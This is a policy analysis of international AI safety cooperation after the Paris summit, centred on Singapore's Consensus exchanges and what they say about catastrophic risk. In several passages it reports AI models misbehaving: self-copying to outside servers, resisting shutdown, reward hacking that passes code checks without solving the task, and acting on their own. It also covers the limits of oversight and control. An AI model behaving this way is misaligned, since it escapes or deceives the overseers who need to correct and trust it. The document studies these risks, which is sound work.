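# Frontier AI safety cooperation through Singapore, India and Korea after the Paris summit

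## Why AI safety work moved to Asian venues after Paris

Governments, scientists and companies cooperate internationally on AI safety to understand and limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. This cooperation took its present form in November 2023, when the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States did the most to sustain it for about the next fifteen months. The official text of the Paris summit in February 2025 barely mentioned the severe dangers, and in the following months the United States turned against much of the international work it had helped to start. Researchers and policy groups carried on, and did a growing share of their work in Singapore, Seoul and New Delhi. It is not obvious whether meetings there kept governments' attention on the gravest risks, and the answer depends partly on what one accepts as evidence.

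### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas older systems each did one. OpenAI's GPT-5 was an example in late 2025. Governments at the 2024 Seoul summit used nearly the same definition, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model that counts this year may not count in two years, and any government that wants a rule for frontier AI must first choose something it can measure.

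Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, crippling cyberattacks or loss of control. Biological weapons are the most concrete example. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment backed by about thirty governments, describes how several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. This does not establish that the models would help, and it is hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops people.

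Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers its developers do not run and keep going when they try to shut it down. Britain's AI safety institute has tested models on the separate steps this would take. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on the other steps. In one laboratory study, which Bengio and colleagues also describe, a model given the chance copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code to new servers. The models in the British tests are now old, and the assessment covers only evidence from before December 2025, so newer systems can probably do more. Loss of control would also require a system with a tendency to use its abilities against human control, and somebody would have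 to deploy it where it could do damage. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think the systems will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

An AI safety institute, whatever its name, is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain set up the first. A British government release, published by India Education Diary as *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, puts the institute's initial funding at £100 million and lists the United States, Japan and Singapore among the countries that followed. The tests of self-copying are typical of the work. Staff break a feared outcome into tasks, then check how many a model can do.

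### From Bletchley Park to Paris

More than 150 officials, executives and academics met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union backed the resulting declaration (UK government, 2023). They accepted in writing that AI might do catastrophic harm and agreed to meet again.

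Britain's achievement was getting Washington and Beijing to sign the same declaration on AI safety, which Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* had not happened before with any major declaration. They acknowledge that Britain lacks the American government's direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight. Its strength was bringing people together. Other countries can do that too, including some that are not close allies of anyone.

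South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, mostly by video. Its programme added innovation and inclusivity to safety. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministers' statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies made voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The leaders also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Its ten initial members later adopted a mission statement, published by the American standards agency NIST, that commits them to seek a common technical understanding of AI risks and of ways to reduce them. The UK government announced that governments planned to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and academics, in time for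 discussion before the next summit, in France.

France co-hosted that summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Its priorities were different: access to AI for poorer countries, public-interest AI projects, jobs, and AI's energy use. Fifty-eight countries, including China, Singapore, South Korea and India, signed the closing statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but the only AI risks they specifically undertook to address were risks to "information integrity", which roughly means the spread of false or manipulated content.

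The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, but this is poor evidence that they were indifferent to catastrophic risk, because the statement contained almost nothing about it. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little to address the "harder questions" around national security. A British minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was skeptical, telling the BBC that it was hard to find what in the text the government objected to. A British AI trade body welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work with American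 partners. Downing Street denied following Washington's lead.

The American reasons were plainer. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vice President Vance (2025) said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and that he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it took off, and the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also said America wanted partners, provided that international rules encouraged AI development.

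A commentary in The Straits Times attributes the Paris summit's tone mainly to France, because President Macron wanted to show off French companies, but it blames mainly American pressure for pushing talk of risk and governance into backrooms. This may overstate the American role, since Donald Trump had been back in office for only three weeks and France had chosen the summit's name and themes long before. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI risk for years, felt that the summit had turned from risk to commercial opportunity. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green regretted the lack of progress on governance but welcomed the shift away from the "AI safety" framing.

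### The American turn

Institutional changes followed Vance's speech over the next year. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which had helped to found an international network, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that regulation had long been passed off as national security. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for dangerous abilities, including those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But it would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

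The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies that try to set frameworks for AI but supported work among like-minded nations. In September the United Nations launched a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance despite American opposition. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the think-tank CSIS, describes that opposition. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that week that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He used nearly the same words in New Delhi five months later, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), on the day the other governments there were due to issue a joint statement.

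By June 2026 the US position had softened slightly. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that the administration was deeply sceptical of supranational bodies but was talking with other countries about coordinating on "real-world harms". His examples, reported in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), were cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. He added that nothing was settled. The same week President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review models for cyber and national security risks before release. Washington was therefore willing to test for some catastrophic risks at home and perhaps to discuss a few of them abroad, but neither Helberg nor CAISI included loss of control among their examples. Interest in safety had also declined outside the United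 States. According to an essay in Lawfare, the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had taken up safety concerns and then scaled them back in favour of talk about prosperity.

### The report that lost one government

The International AI Safety Report shows unusually clearly what the American turn changed. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it, and staff from Britain's institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run it. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, came out just before the Paris summit with contributions from 96 experts. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them, but recommends no policies.

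Each country that backs the report only nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The writers keep full control of the content, and no government has to agree with it. Thirty countries backed the 2025 edition this way, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The American nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists 29 of those 30 countries, including China but not the United States, which declined to back it.

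The loss had little effect on the science. Researchers from Harvard, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. But the US government's name is missing, and most of the leading developers are based in the US. That matters if the report is meant to give an account of the risks that is accepted by every important state. The other credits lean more towards Asia than before. Ministers from Britain and India introduced the second edition, whereas ministers from Britain and France had introduced the first. Two Korean companies, Naver and LG AI Research, joined the reviewers, along with the Indian industry association NASSCOM and AI Safety Asia, though Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reviewed the 2025 edition, no longer appears.

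As the summits broadened, the scientific assessment written for them narrowed and moved closer to catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### What the new hosts offered

Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, argues that a host's priorities and resources determine both what a summit achieves and how far the guests commit themselves. Private groups and university researchers cannot summon ministers, so they depend on a government that will. Until early 2025 the two obvious choices were Britain, which had started the summit series, and America, which had the AI companies.

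After Paris, Washington and London were both less suited to hosting this work. Washington had turned hostile to the summit format. London kept its institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, and continued to support Bengio's assessment. But it had been valuable as a host because it could get the United States and China to sign the same text, and in Paris China signed a text that the United States and Britain both rejected. Safety groups adjusted by asking less of the American government. Uma Kalkar, chief of staff to Nicolas Miailhe, who organises meetings on AI safety, told Axios (2025) that their events had drawn Americans, "not necessarily always government presence". She said it depended on who was ready to have the conversation.

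Singapore offered neutral ground within weeks of the Paris summit. Its government brought researchers together on 26 April 2025 instead of waiting for the next summit, as Davies recounts in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent people, and Davies reports that participants came from 11 countries, including the United States and China. That attendance is the best evidence that Singapore was neutral enough for the purpose. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, told Davies that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". As a contributor to the Consensus, he had a stake in saying so, and scientists can agree on what to study much more easily than governments can agree on what to do.

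South Korea had a new law, the AI Basic Act, which attaches safety duties to the largest models. No summit had managed to do that. India was hosting the next summit, in February 2026, which gave it the largest audience, but its prospects for safety cooperation were the most doubtful. The Indian government put "impact" in the summit's title where Britain had put "safety", and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. Its officials had other priorities, including economic growth. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, called AI probably the last chance for countries like India to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", in a speech that the Atlantic Council quotes.

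American policy explains at most part of safety work's move to Asia. Korea had co-hosted a summit nine months before Paris, and India, as co-host in Paris, was a natural choice for the next one. The case that American policy displaced safety work is strongest for Singapore, where the meeting directly followed Paris and participants described it as a response to that summit.

### How to tell whether a risk stays on the agenda

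A venue keeps a risk on the agenda if participants discuss it, agreed texts name it, duties or funding are attached to it, and later forums take it up. Each of these criteria needs different evidence, and a venue can do well on one and badly on another.

Discussion is the weakest sign because it is the easiest to get. Programmes and attendance lists will show whether it happened, but it matters much more when ministers hold it in the main hall than when people who already agree hold it in side sessions, as happened in Paris. An agreed text is harder to get, since every signatory has to accept the wording, and it is easy to check for any mention of loss of control or biological weapons. The Bletchley text meets this test, but the Paris text does not.

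Duties and funding show whether anyone has to act after a summit ends. A legal requirement on developers counts, and so does a budget for an institute that runs tests. A company's voluntary pledge counts for less, because a company that breaks it faces only some embarrassment. Bletchley did fairly well by this measure, since the British government kept paying for staff to support the scientific assessment requested at the summit.

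Whether later forums take up the same risk is the most telling sign of an earlier venue's influence, and the hardest to interpret. Seoul clearly built on Bletchley. But a later meeting may also take up a risk because a new model or an accident has frightened people, in which case the earlier venue deserves little credit. Stronger evidence is a later text that borrows an earlier one's wording, or a later body that continues an earlier one's work with some of the same people.

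## How Singapore brought rival countries' scientists to an agreed text

At exchanges in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026, Singapore's government asked scientists from rival countries to agree on which AI safety research is worth doing. Each exchange produced an edition of the Singapore Consensus.

### The procedure

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency for digital industry and regulation, organised the first exchange with support from the digital ministry. The one-day meeting on 26 April 2025 drew over 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to SCAI, the conference series it was part of.

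Much of the drafting happened before participants arrived, when a planning committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Three of the academics worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila in Montreal and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They based the draft on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's institute. Another agenda came from NIST, so the US government had some influence on the text through its earlier work.

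The organisers sent the draft to all the participants, and the writers revised it over several rounds, using written comments and discussion at the meeting. Time for discussion was limited, as the programme SCAI (2025) published beforehand gave the three main sessions four hours in total, plus an hour for smaller groups. The sessions covered developing safe systems, assessing risks and controlling systems after release, which are also the three parts of the finished text. Participants could change what went under each heading, but the headings were probably settled before the meeting. The Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, dates the published version 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

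The second exchange started from the text of the first. Some time after the 2025 meeting, three non-profits, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, held a workshop in Singapore with IMDA's support to ask which of the text's priorities had gone out of date. Their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, welcomed people who had never read the original, and 38 people had signed up. The main conference followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, with over 100 participants from 13 countries, compared with 11 countries the year before. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the new edition in July, after much the same rounds of comment as for the first. They added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and leading developers contributed accounts of their own practices.

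A steering committee of 14 replaced the eight academics who had been in charge. It included an IMDA official and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies. Four members came from institutions in mainland China, up from two. Besides providing a venue, the government helped produce the text through IMDA, which supplied two of the seven people who coordinated the writing and four of the seven in the secretariat.

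### Who took part

Both editions list contributors with their employers, so readers can compare the two meetings by type of organisation, though not by nationality, since many of the researchers work abroad.

| Type of body | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Large American AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
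| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese universities and research institutes | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| AI safety institutes outside Singapore | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea | Britain, Japan, South Korea |
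| Some other public bodies | EU AI Office, a Dutch ministry, OECD, New York City's technology office | EU AI Office, India's IT ministry, UN Development Programme |
| US federal government | None | None |

The most important change is the arrival of Chinese companies, five of which had someone on the list in 2026. The Chinese participants in 2025 were academics and researchers at state-backed laboratories, who could speak about safety research but had no say over what a commercial developer released. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, is on neither year's list. The number of people from the large American developers fell from 11 to six, with Google DeepMind going from four to one. These numbers are small and travel schedules might explain them, but they are no evidence that American companies' interest was growing.

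No US federal body appears on either year's list. The only American government employee on the 2025 list worked for New York City. The US AI Safety Institute had nobody on that list, though its counterparts in Britain, Japan and Korea all sent staff. The Chinese state had a closer connection, at least by 2026, through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. India's IT ministry had nobody on the 2025 list but one official on the 2026 list, three months after it hosted the New Delhi summit.

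The exchanges brought together American and Chinese scientists, along with employees of rival companies, but not the two governments. The American government was barely represented.

### Why the participants could agree

Three features of the design made agreement easier, and each of them also limits what the agreement is worth.

Song and colleagues state that contributors gave their views in an individual capacity and that these may differ from their employers' views. A Tsinghua professor could therefore support a passage on loss of control without clearing it with Beijing. An OpenAI researcher could support it too, but nobody can later hold OpenAI to it. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety from Beijing and Singapore, had used an even looser arrangement at a closed workshop in Singapore in December 2024, where over 20 specialists discussed how to test AI for safety. It attributed no remark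 to any individual and warned readers not to treat its summary as endorsed by the participants. Getting people to put their names to a text was a step forward from that.

The organisers also limited the subject to technical research and left out policy. Governments disagree about who should regulate AI, how strictly, and whether America should sell advanced chips to China. Their scientists can still agree that nobody knows how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. Definitions might also have caused disagreement, so the 2025 Singapore Consensus explained how it used each term without claiming that its usage was better than others.

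By 2026 policy had become harder to exclude. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still put policy research out of scope, but they sorted their priorities by policy area to help officials and funders. They also argued that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability if they are to use those methods. This is a mild opinion about policy, and it implies that even a good list of research priorities leaves out much of the problem.

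Finally, the writers pointed to areas of mutual interest, meaning safety knowledge that rivals gain from sharing because it brings little competitive advantage. Both editions credit the idea to a paper by Bucknall and colleagues. The argument is that a model released in one country can help a criminal in another, and a bad enough accident could turn the public against every developer. Developers therefore all gain when any one of them becomes safer, so sharing such knowledge also protects its owner. The examples are ways of verifying what a developer has done, standards for managing risk, tests of dangerous abilities, and the thresholds at which a risk should trigger action.

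The claim became more cautious between the editions. In 2025 an area of mutual interest covered things developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely", while in 2026 it covered things they could work on together with "minimal downside risks". A company that sees no great harm in sharing something may still decide not to share it.

### How far the aircraft comparison goes

Both editions illustrate the argument with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison has some merit, because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general, so neither company can count on gaining from the other's accidents. AI developers may well be in a similar position.

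But aircraft makers share information partly because the law makes them, so aviation mostly shows what competitors will share when they have to. Regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and governments investigate serious accidents under an international convention. Frontier AI has nothing comparable. In October 2026, eighteen months after the first exchange, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was still only proposing a pilot scheme for countries to share the lessons of serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A month earlier, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) had reported a junior minister's view that countries could agree on such reporting. If sharing were as plainly in everyone's interest as the comparison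 with aviation suggests, we would expect more of it already.

The claim that safety knowledge brings little advantage is also doubtful. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues themselves describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. A company that solved those problems first could presumably sell many agents, and would have good reason to keep the solution to itself. The 2026 edition reasonably exempts sensitive intellectual property from areas of mutual interest, but the exemption could cover much of the most useful work.

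Some knowledge is also dangerous to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to describe what useful help would look like, and hackers can use a demanding test of hacking skill for practice. Researchers can share their general methods and withhold the details, but that makes it harder for other laboratories to check the results.

The comparison is weakest for governments. Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries, whereas Washington and Beijing each worry about how the other will use AI militarily, and either might accept a higher risk of accidents to avoid falling behind. Max Tegmark, who sat on both committees, used a nuclear comparison that fits this rivalry better. He told Davies that rival governments do not want nuclear disasters in each other's countries either, and that the companies at the exchange could discuss their safety concerns without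 giving away their "secret sauce". He is surely right that neither government wants a disaster, but the exchanges provide little evidence on whether they will tell each other how to prevent one, since the American government did not attend.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Agreeing on common thresholds, reporting incidents after the danger has passed, and sharing research into whether tests measure what they are supposed to would reveal few commercial or military secrets. These are modest steps, but the tests that governments and companies rely on to spot catastrophic risks depend on them.

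### Why Singapore hosts, and who helps

The digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained her government's motives when she opened the second exchange. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she said Singapore wants to be a leading AI hub but cannot outspend the biggest investors, so it means to compete on trust. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and said companies choosing where to put a research centre should consider stability and good governance as well as talent.

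She also gave a more defensive reason. A few companies in a few countries control most advanced AI, and a state that depends on their systems may be unable to inspect them when something goes wrong. Small countries can do little about this alone, but she thought they could influence international norms and standards together. Hosting the exchange gives Singapore a say in the field even though it builds none of the leading models.

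Catastrophic risk was a fairly small part of the speech. Teo's four main concerns were trust (including scams and faked content), cybersecurity, jobs, and dependence on foreign suppliers. She mentioned loss of control under cybersecurity, as a concern experts were raising, and cited studies suggesting that AI agents might try to spread at the expense of safety. Later she asked researchers to make AI more controllable. It still matters that a serving minister named the risk in an official speech, because this had become rare at summits, but the risk was evidently not her government's main reason for hosting.

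Singapore's relations with both the United States and China help it bring rival countries' scientists together. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025), published a month after the first exchange, described the country as a neutral hub for this work. Staying neutral may become harder, because China has invited Singapore to join a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads its own coalition, Pax Silica. In September 2026 Singapore was still weighing the Chinese invitation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

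Non-profit groups did much of the work alongside IMDA, and their part grew. Concordia AI had two people on the 2025 contributor list. In 2026 its founder, Brian Tse, joined the steering committee, and its staff supplied one of the three lead writers and two members of the secretariat. It was well placed for this because it had ties to both China and Singapore. According to Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an announcement for an event it held there, Tse advises China's main AI conference and belongs to an expert group of the country's AI industry alliance, and the manager who presented Concordia AI's study of Singapore's safety work previously served in the Singaporean government.

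The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had one member in the 2026 secretariat and another among the writing coordinators. Tegmark, its co-founder, was listed under MIT in 2025 and under the institute in 2026. The Safe AI Forum, which arranges meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had two contributors in 2025 and helped run the review workshop. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local group, also helped with the workshop and worked with IMDA and the UN Development Programme to connect the second exchange to the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

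This help weakens the text's credibility, since a sceptic could fairly point out that groups founded to reduce AI risk helped organise the meeting, select the priorities and write them up. The presence of Alibaba, Microsoft and several governments' institutes partly answers this objection, because none of them exists to campaign about catastrophe.

### What "consensus" means when nobody votes

Nobody voted on either edition and no state signed one. The writers describe collecting comments and revising until the text reflected points of "broad consensus", but they describe no rule for deciding when it did and no procedure for recording dissent. In practice, "broad consensus" seems to mean that a small group judged a passage to have wide support and no participant objected strongly enough to stop it.

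The organisers were also looking for agreement from the start. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that the aim was to "demonstrate substantial consensus". That is a slightly odd aim for a meeting meant to find out whether there was any consensus. Tegmark openly acknowledged the politics, telling Davies that the "Singapore government was clever to say yes, there is an agreement." Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, called the text a "promising sign" that the world was coming together on safety. Both men were on the committee that drafted it. Researchers who think catastrophic risk is overblown had less reason to attend, and readers could not tell from the text that they were absent.

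A list of research topics can be extended to include everyone's preferred problem, so nobody has to give anything up to agree on it. Agreement would mean more if the participants had been dividing a fixed budget and had to choose which topics should get no funding.

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials on the OECD's website, presents the result as the shared priorities of over 100 experts and a roadmap that governments could use. It also calls the result a living document, which the second edition confirmed. But being listed as a contributor does not necessarily mean endorsing every priority, and the officials' wording obscures that difference.

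The text is better evidence of what people were willing to be associated with. Scientists in China and the United States, and staff at rival companies, allowed their names and employers to be listed on a document that treats loss of control as a proper subject of research. This is evidence against the claim that only a handful of Western activists worry about it. The document is close to useless as a guide to what their governments would accept in a treaty, or what their employers would do to their own disadvantage.

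### Whether money followed

Funding would be firmer evidence, because a funder has to choose some projects over others. In her May 2026 speech, Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, and hoped these projects would turn dialogue into action. She did not name the funders, the amounts or the projects. As of early December 2026, no funder appears to have announced a grant in response, and there is no public sign that any money has been paid.

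Some people at the exchanges could have made such offers. The 2025 list includes someone from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, and someone from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious scientific projects. The 2026 list includes Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has given heavily to AI safety. The lists don't show that Teo had these people in mind.

Singapore's own spending is easier to trace but hard to connect to the Consensus. In January 2026 the digital ministry announced a national plan for AI research (MDDI, *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan*, 2026). Mothership (2026) reported that the plan's priorities include responsible AI, safeguards against AI risks and protecting AI systems from attack. These overlap with the topics in the 2025 edition, but any rich country's research plan might contain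 them, and most of the plan concerns other things, such as using less energy and training more researchers. A call for proposals that cited the Consensus and paid for work on one of its harder problems would be much better evidence of a link.

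## What the Singapore Consensus says about catastrophic risks

The Singapore Consensus lists dozens of technical research problems and briefly explains why each is hard. Some concern catastrophic risks, but many concern everyday faults, such as models that make things up. The 2026 version describes the gravest dangers more specifically than the 2025 version and expresses more alarm about most of them.

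### The parts of the list

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorted AI safety research into risk assessment, development and control. In 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues kept those three parts and added a fourth, societal resilience.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One open problem is how to measure how much an AI model helps someone who wants to do damage. In uplift studies, researchers compare how well one group does a task with a model and another does it without. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they have to choose harmless tasks and argue that success at them is evidence of the ability to do dangerous ones.

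Development covers deciding how a system should behave, building it to behave that way, and checking that it does. A typical problem is reward hacking. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and a model can learn to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Both editions describe a model that found ways to pass the automatic checks on code it wrote without solving the actual problems.

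Control means watching a finished system and stepping in when it goes wrong. The hardest version is scalable oversight, in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise a stronger one. In one proposal, two strong systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus caution that such methods might stop working once systems are far more capable than people.

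Societal resilience means preparing for the accidents and attacks that other safeguards fail to stop, for example by fixing software flaws in power or water systems before attackers can use them. The Singapore Consensus covered it in a single paragraph of the section on control in 2025. The 2026 version gave it a separate part because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. That seems realistic, but resilience helps with some catastrophic risks much more than with others. Hospitals can prepare for an outbreak, and companies can keep backups in case of a cyberattack. It is much less clear how anyone would prepare for loss of control, which by definition leaves no clear way to recover.

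### Loss of control

The two editions differ most in how they treat disagreement. The 2025 Singapore Consensus quoted the first International AI Safety Report on the range of expert opinion. Some experts thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The Consensus gave this disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. It also cited a one-sentence statement, signed by heads of AI companies and leading researchers, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

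Neither passage is in the 2026 edition, which concentrates instead on precursor capabilities. These are abilities a system would need before it could escape control, and researchers can test them one at a time. Examples include copying itself to other computers, resisting shutdown, and improving the software that surrounds it. The edition adds that these tests provide early evidence about the separate abilities and don't show that any current system could combine them.

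This is a better research programme than arguing about probabilities, but the 2026 edition was wrong to drop its mention of experts' disagreement. They still disagreed, as the second International AI Safety Report made clear earlier that year. Someone who read only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that scientists from rival countries now agreed that loss of control was a serious prospect, when they had agreed on how to study it.

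Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also describe ways of losing control that do not require a system to deceive anyone. They note that people might deliberately release agents that act with little supervision, mention existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and report credible fears that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The evidence for this is thin. An agent that pays its own bills still needs a company to rent it computers, and that company could cut it off if it noticed what it was hosting.

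People could also lose control gradually. The Singapore Consensus describes a scenario from Kulveit and colleagues in which AI systems slowly gain influence over the economy, culture and government, until people can no longer steer their own institutions. This may happen without an accident or a misbehaving model, so tests of individual models would miss it. The edition proposes little beyond further study, informed public discussion and new institutions for dealing with AI agents, and it expresses doubt that existing institutions will adapt in time.

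The most important addition to the Singapore Consensus may be its material on how AI companies use their own models. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone outside has examined them, and by 2026 they were using them to build new models and to help supervise safety. The Singapore Consensus raises the concern that this could speed up progress beyond what society can manage, and that it already makes it harder for companies to understand how their own oversight works. Most testing designed for release would come too late to address this risk. The paper calls for basic measurements that hardly exist yet, such as how research work is divided between people and AI, and whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities. It also suggests a secure way for outside authorities to learn about internal uses that cross a regulatory threshold.

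Both editions of the Singapore Consensus make the same central factual claim, that "current capabilities remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", and both attribute it to the International AI Safety Report. The claim may well have been true both times, but the 2026 edition needed a new argument for it and did not give one. The assessment it relied on covered evidence from before December 2025, and the 2026 edition treats a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as a large advance in hacking ability. In July 2026, the month that edition was published, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted on their own, according to AsiaOne. Those incidents seem to have fallen well short of a permanent loss of control, but they were a reason to check the claim again.

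The 2026 edition dropped some of the more speculative research. The 2025 edition had a section on controlling artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed people at most mental work. It included theoretical work on designing a powerful system that would let authorised people change its goals or switch it off. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* described oversight as that edition's main theme. The equivalent section in 2026 covers "highly capable AI systems" and omits the theory. Practical methods of stopping an agent moved to the companion report.

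### Biology, cyberattacks and open-weight models

The 2025 Singapore Consensus mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks mainly as examples of things to test for. The 2026 document makes definite claims about both. Some include numbers, and some are better supported than others.

The most alarming statement in the Singapore Consensus is that a "major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years". It says this because several developers' tests no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone misuse biology, and because other developers were about to release similarly capable models that anyone could download and alter. It adds that models have surpassed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks (standardised tests of what a model can do).

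The benchmark claim is accurate but limited, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. It comes from a 2025 test by Götting and colleagues, with questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. The best model got about 44% right, while virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialisms. The Singapore Consensus also cites a study of laboratory work itself. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

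Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues mention this trial only as an example of an uplift study and leave out its result. This is a serious omission because few studies test so directly whether a model's knowledge gives a beginner real ability. The trial does not settle the question, since the models it tested were about a year old by July 2026, and someone with training might gain more from them than a novice would. The forecast of "months or years" may still be right, but it rests mostly on developers being unable to rule out the risk, which is weaker evidence than the wording suggests.

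The Singapore Consensus has stronger evidence for its claims about cyberattacks, because some of the attacks have already happened. Its main example is a 2025 campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to carry out largely automated intrusions. At one point it describes Anthropic as having detected and blocked an attempt, but Anthropic itself reported that the attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them.

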